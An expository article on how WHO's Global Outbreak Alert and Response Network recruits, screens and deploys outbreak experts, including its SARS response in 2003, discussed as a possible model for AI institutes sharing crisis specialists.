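# The WHO Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network as a model for pooling AI crisis experts

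## What GOARN is and why AI institutes might copy it

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a partnership of institutions that lend experts to countries facing a disease outbreak or other public health emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, has coordinated it since April 2000. Its members, called partner institutions, include national public health agencies, universities, laboratories, UN bodies and aid organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières. The network had more than 390 partner institutions by September 2026, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).

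GOARN exists because the skills for fighting an epidemic are rare and thinly spread. A serious outbreak calls for epidemiologists to trace how the disease is moving, laboratory scientists to identify it, clinicians to treat it, and people who can explain all this to a frightened public. A country may need few of these specialists most of the time, but during an outbreak it may need more than it has, while people with the right training are working in dozens of institutions abroad. GOARN finds some of those people, gets them to the country that asked for help, and sends them home a few weeks later. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Few people can work out why an advanced AI system has gone wrong, and they work in different institutions in different countries.

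### Outbreak response before 2000

Foreign experts went to outbreaks long before GOARN. WHO had always relied on outside laboratories and specialists, and many other organisations sent teams. Nobody coordinated them, as WHO recalled in *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025), and the responses were worse as a result. In *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues (2014) called the earlier operations "sometimes chaotic and fragmented".

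These judgments come from insiders. Mackenzie sat on the network's first Steering Committee and Drury managed the network, so both had reason to remember the earlier period as bad. But outsiders were also unhappy at the time. The Nuffield Trust (1999), a British health policy charity, cited recent outbreaks of Ebola, meningitis and plague as evidence that global alerts and global responses were both hard to make work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that in 1995 both WHO's member states and a US government science council had judged the world's disease surveillance inadequate. These criticisms were mostly about detecting and diagnosing outbreaks, and less about what happened after foreign teams arrived, so the founders' own testimony is the main evidence for the disorder on the ground.

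WHO called a meeting in Geneva on 26–28 April 2000, and 121 representatives of 67 institutions came. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the participants considered outbreaks too numerous and too scattered for any one organisation to handle, and thought only a partnership of national and international institutions could work effectively in the political and economic trouble that often surrounds them. They agreed to form a network that would work alongside existing laboratories and surveillance systems without replacing them. WHO would coordinate the network, supply its secretariat and find much of the money. About 20 representatives of the partners would form its steering committee. A smaller interim committee would settle the details, including a code of practice for fieldwork and for resolving conflicts.

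The meeting created a standing arrangement for finding and moving existing experts. It was in use within six months, when Ebola broke out around the town of Gulu, Uganda, in October 2000. Heymann, Rodier and colleagues write in *Hot Spots in a Wired World* (2001) that a WHO-coordinated team was on site within 24 hours of the first suspected cases and that 22 partners sent 120 professional staff during the response. In May 2001 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, formally recognised the network.

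### Partners, support team and committee

GOARN has three parts. The partner institutions supply the people. The Operational Support Team, made up of WHO staff in Geneva and the regional offices, runs the network from day to day, circulating requests for help and organising the missions. The Steering Committee governs the network, approves its work plan and admits new partners. It has 21 members, 20 from partner institutions and one from WHO.

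In the early years the committee also reviewed the results of field missions and suggested changes for the next ones. Mackenzie and colleagues say this became harder as missions multiplied and money for meetings ran short, and the committee turned mainly to advising on the network's development. WHO's role is large enough to raise questions about GOARN's independence, though most partners told an external review that the balance was about right.

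GOARN's founders conceived it as a partnership between WHO and the major technical institutes, so individuals cannot join. According to Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, a partner institution must keep paying its expert's salary during a mission and arrange for someone else to cover the expert's work at home. Requiring institutional membership is practical because a volunteer who signed up alone could not promise either of these things. Each institution also appoints a focal point, who receives requests and proposes colleagues to meet them.

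Institutions can also bring equipment. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out in Angola in 2005, the Public Health Agency of Canada ran a mobile laboratory at the epicentre in Uíge, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a second one in the capital. The two laboratories' results agreed closely. The drawback of institutional membership is that willing experts can go only if their employers release them.

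The founders also agreed on guiding principles. WHO's *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) strategy 2022-2026* (2023) lists the current ten, which build on the text of 2000 with minor recent changes. The most suitable experts should reach the affected country as fast as possible, support the national effort, respect local law and customs, and leave the country better prepared for the next outbreak. Partners should have a fair chance to take part and should keep their independence.

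These aims can conflict. If one large agency always has the best-qualified person available, sending the best person quickly means sending that agency's staff every time, and the other partners never get a turn or gain experience. The principles do not rank speed and fairness, so whoever handles the request has to decide between them.

GOARN's principles are backed by working protocols, including a clear chain of command in the field. Heymann and colleagues explain that this helps stop anyone from collecting samples of a lethal pathogen in the confusion and using them to do harm. An emergency brings many strangers close to dangerous material, so a network that sends them has to control what they take away.

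### From 60 founders to more than 390 partners

According to WHO's staff manual, GOARN began with 60 institutions, slightly fewer than attended the Geneva meeting. By 2014 it had 153 institutions and 37 networks with another 355 members between them, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. The strategy for 2022–2026 listed more than 270 partners. *Inaugural meeting of Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network partners from Australia* (Dearing, Christopherson and colleagues, 2024) put the number at over 300 in February 2024, and WHO put it at over 310 in April 2025.

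The number of partners has risen steeply since then, to more than 390 in about 17 months. Part of the rise came from the Western Pacific, WHO's region for East Asia, Australia and the Pacific islands, which went from 77 partners at the end of 2024 to 94 in August 2026. The long-term trend is clear enough, but the figures are not all counts of the same thing, because some partners are single institutions and others are networks with many members of their own.

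GOARN wanted more partners partly for their languages and locations. Early on it had plenty of expertise on paper, but a mission to a French-speaking district needs people who speak French, and help from a neighbouring country can arrive sooner. However, the number of partners is a poor guide to how many people travel. Salmon and Effler reviewed every deployment to, from or within the Western Pacific from 2000 to 2024 and found 408, supplied by 64 partners. The data cover only one region, but the network had more than 310 partners by the end of that period, so most of them supplied none of these deployments.

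### Alert and response

The network's name joins two functions, alert and response, that work quite differently. Heymann and colleagues divided the process into four phases: collecting reports and rumours of outbreaks, verifying them, telling those who need to know, and containing the disease. The first three make up the alert function.

When GOARN began, WHO staff and software called the Global Public Health Intelligence Network did much of the alert work. The software, which WHO had developed with Canada's health ministry, searched websites and news wires for signs of unusual disease. It picked up the first report of 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. WHO then sent a weekly list of suspected and confirmed outbreaks to more than 800 people, but stopped when new international rules made such information confidential.

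The partners become indispensable in the fourth phase, response, because WHO cannot staff a large field operation by itself. Response is also the function that matters most for AI institutes considering how to pool their staff. Alert is relevant to pooling mainly because nobody can ask for experts until somebody has noticed a problem.

### Surge capacity, rosters and deployments

Surge capacity is the extra skilled staff an organisation can call on when an emergency exceeds its normal workforce. IANPHI (2026), the international association of national public health institutes, broke it down into four questions: how large a response can be, how quickly it can start, how long it can last, and where the people and supplies come from. GOARN's experts all come from jobs elsewhere, so the network's capacity depends on how many people its partners can spare at the time.

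One way to organise a surge is a roster, a list of named people whom an organisation has already vetted and who have agreed to be available. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) keeps one. The World Economic Forum (2024) published UNDP's own count of more than 2,450 people deployed through the roster that year, with software matching candidates to posts by skill, language and availability. GOARN usually starts with institutions instead. When a request goes out, their focal points look among their colleagues for someone who fits. This avoids having to keep a long list of names up to date, but the search for a willing person starts only after the emergency has begun.

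A deployment is one expert's assignment to one response, usually in the affected country and less often remotely. It typically lasts four to eight weeks, but WHO allows longer stays if the expert's home institution agrees. In the Western Pacific data, 349 people carried out the 408 deployments, and one of them was deployed six times.

Salmon and Effler count 3,635 experts sent to 184 operations worldwide between April 2000 and the end of 2024, for a total of about 121,000 days of work. On average, each expert worked roughly 33 days, each operation received about 20 experts, and about 13 people were deployed on any given day.

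An average of thirteen is small for a network with this reputation. UNDP's roster deployed two-thirds as many people in a single year, though for a much wider range of jobs. Deployments also vary widely around that average, and 120 people went to Uganda in the first year. Still, GOARN is best understood as a way to place a few people with scarce skills in a response that the affected country runs and mostly staffs. WHO now describes GOARN's role similarly, as bringing in only the expertise missing locally.

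### Why the comparison with AI arises

AI institutes are government technical bodies that test advanced AI systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute. They are small, the specialists they need are scarce, and an incident could overwhelm any one of them. People in many countries use the same few AI models over the internet, so a fault or an attack could cross borders within hours. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution around the world. They want governments to give the institutes formal crisis-response duties and funding before such a failure happens. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that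 no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident and that there is no standing technical capacity to diagnose one. GOARN is worth studying because it shows how institutions can share scarce experts across borders without permanently giving up their staff. Its design may not carry over to AI, because its record concerns disease, which usually breaks out in one place first and leaves other countries with experts to spare, whereas a failure in a widely used AI model might hit many countries at once.

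## How experts are requested, chosen and sent

GOARN sends people only to countries that want them. Mackenzie and colleagues report that every mission in the network's first 13 years was invited or requested by the affected WHO member state and supported its health authorities. In a fairly ordinary case in April 2017, GOARN circulated a request for help with an outbreak of acute watery diarrhoea in Ethiopia. The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, a British partner institution that specialises in outbreaks abroad, sent three people for four weeks: two epidemiologists and a specialist in managing patients' care. In *GOARN Deployments*, Carmichael (2021) counts 12 GOARN deployments by the team since 2017, some of them remote.

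The country, WHO, the experts' employers and the experts themselves must all agree before a deployment can go ahead.

### From alert to request

The process starts with an alert from WHO, a member state or another health organisation. Salmon and Effler say the usual causes are major natural disasters and diseases that could spread quickly or pose a serious international risk. The affected country and WHO then assess the situation and work out which skills the country lacks. It might need someone to run a laboratory, advise hospitals on infection control or, if the disease comes from animals, examine livestock. Most often it needs epidemiologists. In the Western Pacific records, half of the 408 deployments were for epidemiology and surveillance, which involve finding cases and tracking how a disease spreads. Laboratory support was the next most common, with 53.

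The national health authorities then decide whether to ask for help through WHO. If they don't ask, the process ends there. They may not ask because their own staff can manage, or because they do not want foreigners examining the outbreak. WHO is less free to refuse, because the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states and WHO deal with health threats, require it to assist a state that asks.

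The Operational Support Team turns the country's needs into a request for assistance, which describes the outbreak, the expertise the country wants, how urgent the need is and how long the work will probably last. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the request also states the qualifications and work experience an expert must have, the location and the minimum stay. The request comes with terms of reference, a written description of the expert's tasks. WHO agrees these with the national authorities in advance, so the ministry and the expert both know what the job is before the expert arrives.

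The team posts the request on the GOARN Knowledge Platform, an online system that focal points in all the partner institutions can use, so a small university sees the same notice as a large national agency.

### Offers and selection

A focal point who receives the request passes it on to colleagues and looks for someone with the right skills and languages who can stay long enough. Loi (2025), in *IOA Network Session*, a presentation by GOARN's operations manager, says the focal point then uploads an offer and the candidate's CV to the platform. By uploading them, the focal point certifies that the candidate's skills and experience match the request. Experts who belong to a partner institution may also submit offers themselves, according to WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), the terms it gave to volunteers.

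Partners contribute voluntarily, so an institution that cannot spare anyone makes no offer. Experts can also decline. Membership therefore demands little of an institution, which probably helps explain why so many have joined, but WHO cannot know in advance how many offers a request will bring. Salmon and Effler list sustaining these voluntary contributions among GOARN's persistent difficulties.

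The Operational Support Team screens the offers and sends WHO's regional or country office those that meet all the requirements. That office shares them with the national authorities, who choose among the candidates and can turn down all of them.

The candidates whom partners propose need screening. Salmon and colleagues found that many of those proposed during the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet the minimum requirements, and some had never worked in an international outbreak team. They suspected that less experienced staff were keen to gain such experience. They also found that focal points varied in how well they knew the procedure, so a focal point's certificate cannot replace a second check.

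Leaving the final choice to the government lets the health ministry pick someone who will work under it, often with sensitive information about its citizens, and the ministry is more likely to cooperate with an expert it has picked. But this also gives officials who are already dealing with an outbreak another decision to make, and they may reject a good candidate for reasons unrelated to skill. How often either problem arises is unclear. Salmon and Effler examined deployments that took place and did not systematically record political or logistical obstacles, so their data cannot show how many requests went unanswered or how many suitable experts a government refused.

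When GOARN experts reinforce WHO's emergency teams at its headquarters, WHO makes the choice rather than a government. For these assignments, WHO's staff manual requires an assessment of the need and approval from either the incident manager, who runs WHO's response, or a department director. The expert serves as a temporary adviser, normally for no more than 60 days.

An expert selected for a country mission gets a confirmation email. Under the 2018 terms, the expert's own doctor then carries out a medical check, a WHO personnel officer prepares the contract, and the UN Department of Safety and Security clears the journey after the expert has passed two online security courses. The expert may also need a visa. A bad medical result, a refused clearance or a missing visa can still prevent the expert from going.

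### What WHO provides and what the employer pays

WHO relies on its partners for response teams, and the partners rely on WHO for "leadership, information, logistics and security", according to *Make science evolve into a One Health approach to improve health*, a white paper on human and animal health. The expert's employer pays their salary, maintains their benefits and usual health and accident insurance, and arranges cover for their work at home. WHO pays for an economy-class ticket and other necessary travel, and provides a daily allowance for accommodation, food and local transport.

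WHO also gives the expert an unpaid short-term consultant contract, with a nominal value of one US dollar under the 2018 terms. The contract provides basic health insurance and security cover, and it brings the expert into the UN security system on the same terms as other WHO employees on mission. Without this status, a visiting scientist would be much harder for WHO to protect or supervise.

The insurance was fairly limited in 2018. WHO paid a premium of $1.30 a day, which covered up to $50,000 of treatment for an accident or emergency illness, including at most $10,000 for medical evacuation. If an expert died in an accident, the insurer would pay three times a reference salary, or about $437,000 at the rate WHO quoted. Experts were covered for death from illness only if they bought an optional policy at $3.21 a day. This is an odd gap for people whom WHO sends into epidemics, although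 the employer's insurance might fill it. WHO may have improved the terms since.

Salmon and Effler count about 121,000 person-days on missions between 2000 and 2024, or roughly 330 years of work. Some of the people sent were WHO staff, but partner employers paid for most specialists and did not charge WHO for their time. The 2018 terms also list no charges for the country receiving the experts, so a poor country can get a specialist it could not afford to hire.

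The weakness of the arrangement is that the burden falls on whichever employer agrees to release an expert. A national agency with hundreds of epidemiologists can easily spare one, but a small laboratory may have nobody else who can do the job. Salmon and colleagues observed that institutes with an international mandate were better equipped to propose experts and support them on mission. The British team that went to Ethiopia, for example, responds to outbreaks abroad as part of its normal work, and most of its deployments go through GOARN. Salmon and Effler credit the salary arrangement with making the network possible, but question whether partners can sustain it during large or long emergencies.

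### Working under WHO and the ministry

WHO's regional and country offices organise the briefings. In the field, the expert works on WHO's team. The health ministry leads the work, and WHO's representative in the country or a team leader supervises the expert. The terms of reference set out the expert's tasks, which might include improving surveillance, treating patients or setting up laboratory tests.

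The employer gives up much of its control over the expert it sends. The expert reports first to the WHO office and has to follow its procedures and ethical rules, which take precedence over the employer's. The expert also needs clearance from both the team managing the response in the country and WHO in Geneva before publishing any scientific paper about the mission. The publication rule could be a real sacrifice for a university, since an outbreak of a rare disease may offer a researcher the best data of their career. But the affected country has good reason to want the rule, because it might hesitate to invite foreign scientists if they could publish its data without asking.

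At the end of the stay, the expert writes a mission report and takes part in a debriefing. The incident manager in the country, or someone acting for the manager, clears the report before it goes to the Operational Support Team. The ministry, WHO and the partner institutions can then normally see it. Experts may be less willing to criticise the response because the person running it approves their reports. Debriefings give them another chance to speak, sometimes candidly. Salmon and colleagues drew on these debriefings for their account of unqualified candidates and poorly informed focal points.

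### Volunteers for each event

GOARN generally works without a standing roster, so the whole process, from the notice to the ministry's choice, starts again with each request. A good candidate may be on holiday, on another mission, or working for a manager who will not release anyone that month.

As a partial remedy, Salmon and colleagues suggest that each partner compile its own roster of experts who are ready to deploy. A focal point could then approach suitable people at once instead of waiting for volunteers. Partners are well placed to compile these rosters because they know their own staff and would know who had changed jobs.

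Even so, a roster would only shorten the search. An employer may agree in January that an epidemiologist is available but need that person at home in June, and the ministry would still have to choose. Rosters would help most with ordinary outbreaks, when plenty of suitable people are free but nobody has asked them yet.

Remote support is another way to get more help from the same pool of experts. Salmon and colleagues describe a case in which two experts travelled to the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands while a senior colleague with long field experience advised them remotely. They recommend doing this more often, partly because it lets senior people help when they cannot leave home for a month.

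### Training

GOARN began training its responders in 2005 because its Steering Committee had noticed early on that the partners had plenty of epidemiologists, microbiologists and clinicians, but relatively few people who knew how to lead a team or coordinate a whole response. According to *Training for outbreak response through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Christensen, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), the programme assumes that experts already have the technical knowledge and teaches them to work under pressure in a foreign country with strangers from other disciplines and cultures.

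The first courses took place in a classroom. After an outside evaluation in 2009, GOARN replaced them with a seven-day exercise, launched in 2011. Participants join an international team in a fictitious South-East Asian country during the first six weeks of an outbreak of unknown cause. They must divide up the work, set priorities and deliver results while health officials, politicians and the public grow impatient. The course was expensive to run, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa took up many of the people and much of the money. GOARN held it only three more times up to 2015, with 24 to 27 participants each time.

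In 2016 the partners agreed on a training programme with three levels. The first is a set of free online courses on the basics. Experts must complete the required ones before they deploy, unless they have taken equivalent courses elsewhere. The second level is the outbreak exercise, which GOARN cut to five days. About 80% of that time is now spent on the simulation, with costumes, props and role play in real hospitals and WHO offices. The third level trains experienced responders to lead. There are also workshops of one or two days, often for national programmes that train field epidemiologists.

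Between 2016 and 2019 GOARN offered 144 places on the exercise, across six courses, and received more than 900 applications. The organisers select people using CVs and interviews. They also consider how likely each applicant is to go on a mission, which is sensible given how few places there are. Each applicant needs a letter from their employer supporting future deployment. This gets employers to consider, before an emergency, whether they could release the person, although the letter is not a binding promise.

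GOARN tried to expand by letting partners run the exercise themselves, but no single institution had all the necessary disciplines. Christensen and colleagues point out that the network had created the course because of this same gap. Groups of partners from one country or region might be able to run the exercise together.

It is still uncertain whether the training leads to better responses. Christensen and colleagues report enthusiastic feedback from graduates, and the courses test what participants have learned, but neither shows whether people perform better in a real outbreak. In 2021 GOARN was still looking for ways to check whether the people it trained went on to deploy. Three of the paper's five authors gave WHO as their affiliation, so the paper is more useful for explaining how the programme works than for judging its success.

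### How many people go, and for how long

Salmon and Effler provide the fullest published account of GOARN's deployments. They took the records from the Knowledge Platform, checked possible duplicates by hand, and calculated counts and medians. They give only overall totals for deployments outside the Western Pacific. They warn that early records may be incomplete and that the records leave out informal help, so the true numbers could be higher. They did not try to measure how much difference the experts made.

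Two other sources from inside the network give slightly different global totals. Dividing the totals gives the last two columns below.

| Source | Data up to | Experts or deployments | Person-days | Average days each | Average number in the field per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and colleagues | 2023 | 3,573 | 122,000 | 34 | 14 |
| Salmon and Effler | end of 2024 | 3,635 | 121,000 | 33 | 13 |
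| Loi | 2024 | 3,600 | 117,000 | 32–33 | 13 |

At least one of the person-day totals is wrong, because a running total cannot fall as more people deploy. WHO may have removed duplicates or changed how it counts. But the differences are only about 4%, and the averages barely change.

It is also unclear whether these sources' figures are for people or trips. Salmon and Effler report 3,635 experts, while Loi reports a nearly identical number of international deployments. In the Western Pacific data, there were about a sixth more trips than people because 40 people went more than once. If the global figure is for trips, and repeat trips were as common elsewhere, GOARN has sent about 3,100 different people.

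The average of about 20 experts per operation is more misleading. Salmon and Effler list 18 operations within the Western Pacific, and half of them involved four experts or fewer. Four operations accounted for about 80% of the deployments: SARS in 2003, avian influenza in Viet Nam in 2004, the disaster response in the Philippines in 2013, and COVID-19. GOARN therefore spends most of its time finding a handful of specialists for an outbreak in one country, but every few years it has to find dozens for a much larger emergency.

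Deployments also vary in length. In the Western Pacific data, the median was 27 days, the middle half lasted between 16 and 42 days, and the longest, in Papua New Guinea during the pandemic, lasted 191 days. At least half of these deployments were shorter than the four to eight weeks that WHO describes as typical.

Longer stays are probably part of the explanation. Mackenzie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that most stays lasted one to four weeks. WHO's terms for volunteers gave four to six weeks as typical in 2018, and its staff manual gave four to eight in 2023. These are general descriptions, not yearly measurements, but the upper end of the range rises each time.

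Employers accept short missions more readily, but short missions make the response harder to run. At the median length, a post that lasts six months needs six or seven people in succession, and each has to learn the local situation and win the trust of the same officials. Salmon and colleagues found that experts who stayed longer during the pandemic understood the context better and could adapt their advice to it. But the longer postings ruled out many candidates who could not spare the time, so GOARN cannot easily combine long missions with a large pool of people who already have full-time jobs.

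### How quickly experts arrive

WHO's *Emergency response framework* (2024), its internal rules for emergencies, commits the organization to "deploy sufficient expert staff and material resources early in the event" and sets performance standards for WHO's response. These are targets and do not measure how long partners' experts have actually taken to arrive.

No systematic figures appear to have been published for the time between a request and an expert's arrival. Salmon and Effler conclude that GOARN is capable of rapid action and has been highly effective, but they base this on the number and variety of deployments and the growth in partners. A network could do well on all of these measures and still be slow. Salmon and colleagues describe how visas, cancelled flights and quarantine rules delayed experts during the pandemic, but don't say by how many days.

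The best-known figure is the 24 hours a team took to reach the Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2000. People who ran the operation reported it, and it describes a single case from the network's first year. It covers only the first team on site, not how long the rest of the 120 staff took to arrive or how long a partner normally needs to find and release someone.

An independent evaluation offers some support for the claim that GOARN is fast. The Steering Committee commissioned it from outside experts, and Sondorp, Ansell, Stevens and Denton delivered it in 2011. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the evaluators found that GOARN had been a capable and effective way for countries to respond together in its first nine years, because it improved coordination in the field and rapidly deployed experts when and where they were needed. The evaluators seem to have relied at least partly on the partners'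 own views, since they apparently asked partners about GOARN's independence from WHO.

This is better evidence than GOARN's own publicity because the evaluators came from outside, but it is still weak evidence about speed. Mackenzie and colleagues give no response times in their summary and do not explain how the evaluators decided that deployment had been rapid. Partners can judge whether a mission seemed well organised, but few of them would know how it compared with others. The evaluation also predates both the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19. A separate review of the 2009 influenza pandemic, also from 2011, found that GOARN's partners were vital to WHO's work, but this does not show how quickly they were deployed.

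WHO could probably answer that question from its own records. The data Salmon and Effler extracted include the dates when GOARN activated each operation and the dates of each deployment, so WHO should be able to calculate how long after activation each expert set out. To find the cause of a delay, it would also need to know when the first suitable offer came in, when the ministry made its choice, and when the contract and visa were ready. Offers already go through the same platform, so WHO may have some of those dates too.

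## SARS in 2003: field teams and laboratories working together

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral pneumonia that first appeared in southern China in November 2002. Travellers carried it to more than two dozen countries, and it infected 8,098 people and killed 774. WHO declared it contained on 5 July 2003. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, call it the first outbreak GOARN had dealt with that was spreading rapidly between countries. Most of the network's earlier missions had gone to one country at a time, but during SARS it had to help several at once, while scientists were still working out what the disease was.

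### Three months of partial warnings

The first known SARS case occurred in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. WHO received hints of the outbreak within days. According to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), an audit of the SARS response, a WHO influenza expert at a workshop in Beijing on 23 November heard from a Guangdong participant about a serious outbreak that was killing patients and infecting hospital staff. Four days later, the software that scanned the news for WHO picked up reports of a flu outbreak in China.

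WHO asked China for information twice in early December. Heymann and Rodier, who both worked at WHO, describe the detailed reply of 12 December as reassuring. Chinese laboratories had found that 22 of 23 influenza viruses were type B, and the number of cases was normal for the season. The reply may well have been accurate. Guangdong seems to have had outbreaks of influenza and SARS at the same time, and the influenza made the first wave of SARS harder to detect.

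On 23 January 2003 Guangdong's health authorities completed a report on the new pneumonia's symptoms, spread and prevention. They sent it to hospitals in the province but not to Hong Kong or WHO. China's health ministry officially reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February, with 305 cases and five deaths, and WHO alerted GOARN's partners on 20 February. The next day an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where he passed the virus to at least 16 people. Some of them took it to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Hospitals there treated the first patients without suspecting a new disease, five weeks or more after Guangdong had completed its report.

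### Sending the teams

Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor already working in Hanoi, Viet Nam, saw several unusual pneumonia cases at the city's French Hospital and notified WHO's regional office on 28 February. By the time a support team arrived on 8 March, 14 hospital staff were ill. Urbani also caught SARS and died on 29 March.

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and sent an emergency alert to GOARN's partners the next day. On 15 March it named the disease and warned travellers about it. GOARN teams were working at all the main outbreak sites by 20 March, according to the chronology in WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

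| Place | First report or request | Arrival of a team |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 28 February: Urbani notifies WHO | 8 March |
| Hong Kong | From 7 March: hospital staff fall ill | Early March, before the alert of 12 March |
| Singapore | 14 March: health ministry reports three cases | By 20 March |
| Beijing | 11 February: health ministry reports the Guangdong outbreak | 23 February, and a second team on 23 March |
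| Guangdong | 10 March: health ministry asks WHO for technical help | 3 April |

GAO's statement that WHO sent teams into the field within 48 hours of a request is hard to check, because WHO's chronology gives no exact arrival date for Singapore and dates a formal request only for China. It is still some of the best evidence available on GOARN's speed because it comes from an outside auditor, but GAO relied partly on interviews with WHO officials and did not list the requests and arrivals. In Hanoi, the team arrived eight days after Urbani's warning, but it is unknown how much of that time came after Viet Nam's request.

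China was much slower to let teams in. The WHO team that reached Beijing on 23 February got little information, and officials refused its repeated requests to visit Guangdong. John Mackenzie, later the lead author of the network's history, headed the five-person team that arrived on 23 March. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported that his team compared Chinese and WHO case definitions and concluded, while still in Beijing, that most of the reported pneumonia cases were SARS. The team reached Guangdong on 3 April, 24 days after the ministry asked WHO for help and 39 days after the first team landed in Beijing.

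WHO could not compel states to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations then required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments tried to close this gap when they revised the regulations in 2005.

The secrecy before 21 February probably did more damage than the refusals afterwards, since a visit to Guangdong could not undo the virus's spread beyond the province. But the refusals also did harm, because Guangdong's hospitals had the longest experience of the disease and had stored samples from many patients, which foreign scientists could not examine. In Beijing, WHO's team did not get into the military hospitals until 15 April. The next day it estimated that the city might have as many as 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. Four days later China announced 339 previously undisclosed cases.

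### How many experts went

Salmon and Effler count 78 GOARN deployments for SARS to China, Singapore and Viet Nam, with 22 from within the Western Pacific and 56 from other regions. Those 56 make up nearly a third of all deployments the region received from elsewhere between 2000 and 2024.

GAO gives a higher figure of 115 specialists from 26 institutions in 17 countries, plus 80 whom WHO's regional office arranged to send. GOARN's early records may be incomplete, and GAO may have counted more places. Either way, the network sent roughly a hundred people.

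GAO also reports that about two-thirds of the 115 came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which looks too high. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of a US workshop, includes CDC's breakdown by country. It lists 79 deployments to Asia, about two-thirds of 115, but 30 of those were to Taiwan, which is not a WHO member and which CDC helped directly, outside GOARN. Without Taiwan, CDC supplied 49, or about 43% of the 115, though it was still by far the largest single supplier.

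The teams were small and had specific tasks. Five experts reviewed clinical and epidemiological data in China to improve case detection in Guangdong. Another four went to Hong Kong, where SARS had put 213 residents of one housing estate in hospital. The Hong Kong team included environmental engineers. It began work on 28 April, according to the Hong Kong government's *WHO team arrives to study SARS outbreak*.

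### Thirteen laboratories and one website

Without knowing what caused SARS, doctors could isolate patients but could not test for the disease. WHO therefore set up a second kind of pool, in which experts stayed in their own laboratories and shared their work. WHO staff telephoned leading laboratories over the weekend of 15–16 March, and all of them agreed to join. The network started on 17 March with 11 laboratories in nine countries. Two more, from Beijing and Guangdong, joined in early April.

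WHO looked for laboratories that had worked with it before, could detect many kinds of microbe and could obtain SARS samples. The laboratories also had to be able to prove that a virus causes a disease, which involves finding the virus in patients, growing it and reproducing the illness in animals.

The laboratories held a conference call every day. Between calls they posted microscope pictures, genetic sequences and test protocols on a secure WHO website, and sent each other patient samples and live virus. Several laboratories could examine samples from the same patient at the same time and check a surprising result almost immediately. WHO already had a model in its long-standing influenza network, which included some of the same laboratories, although Mackenzie and Merianos's *The legacies of SARS* describes the global response as a new way of working internationally.

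Members were competitors, so they agreed on rules about data. They could use what they learned from each other only to advance the joint project, and sharing a result outside the network required permission from the laboratory that had produced it. They also kept data on cases and samples apart from epidemiological information, to avoid discrepancies between laboratory results and a country's official case count.

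The arrangements for credit were looser. WHO (2003) wrote on its project page that the members deserved "full credit" for what the network achieved. Members announced the main result together, but laboratories also published papers under their own names. A scientist could therefore show rivals an unfinished result without giving up the chance to publish it. Little beyond trust, and perhaps the wish to be invited again, enforced these arrangements.

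The network began with a false lead. On 18 March, German laboratories reported what looked like a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles and mumps, in samples from a patient in Frankfurt. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reported uncertain signs of human metapneumovirus, which virologists at the time placed in the same family. By 20 March, research was focused on paramyxoviruses, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. The laboratory in Rotterdam had discovered human metapneumovirus and could test for it well, so it sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to collect samples. On 21 March, it told the other laboratories that the samples from the patients in Germany were all negative.

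Later that day the University of Hong Kong emailed the network to say it had grown an unknown virus from two patients. SARS patients had rising levels of antibodies to this virus, while blood donated long before the outbreak had none. On 22 March CDC saw that a virus from another patient looked like a coronavirus, and genetic sequencing confirmed that it was one the next day. The laboratories had found the right virus on the network's fifth day and identified its family on the seventh.

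Proof took longer because some patients also had metapneumovirus, and SARS might have required both viruses. In early April the Rotterdam laboratory infected monkeys with either virus or with both in succession. The coronavirus alone produced the full disease, metapneumovirus alone caused only a mild runny nose, and the combination did not make the animals sicker. On 16 April, 30 days after its first call, the network announced that the new coronavirus was the cause.

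| Laboratory | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| University of Hong Kong | Grew the virus, linked it to patients through antibodies and gave it to other members |
| CDC, Atlanta | Identified the virus as a coronavirus, posted materials for a genetic test and developed an antibody test |
| Erasmus University, Rotterdam | Ruled out metapneumovirus in the German cluster and ran the monkey experiments |
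| Hamburg, with Frankfurt and Marburg | Grew and partly sequenced the virus, and refined the genetic test |
| Government Virus Unit, Hong Kong | Supplied microscope pictures and found the virus in patients' faeces |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | Reported the first signs of metapneumovirus |
| Singapore General Hospital | Reported virus particles in patients' samples and grew an agent in cells |
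| National Institute of Infectious Diseases, Tokyo | Ruled out many known viruses in the first Hanoi patient and later developed tests |
| National Microbiology Laboratory, Winnipeg | Reported both viruses in Canadian patients and sent blood serum to Rotterdam |
| Institut Pasteur, Paris | Found coronavirus in respiratory samples, while a unit in Lyon ran tests in mice and hamsters |
| Central Public Health Laboratory, London | Detected influenza and metapneumovirus in some suspected cases |
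| Guangdong Center for Disease Control | Found coronavirus in two samples |
| Virological Institute, Beijing | Reported chlamydia bacteria in samples from patients who had died |

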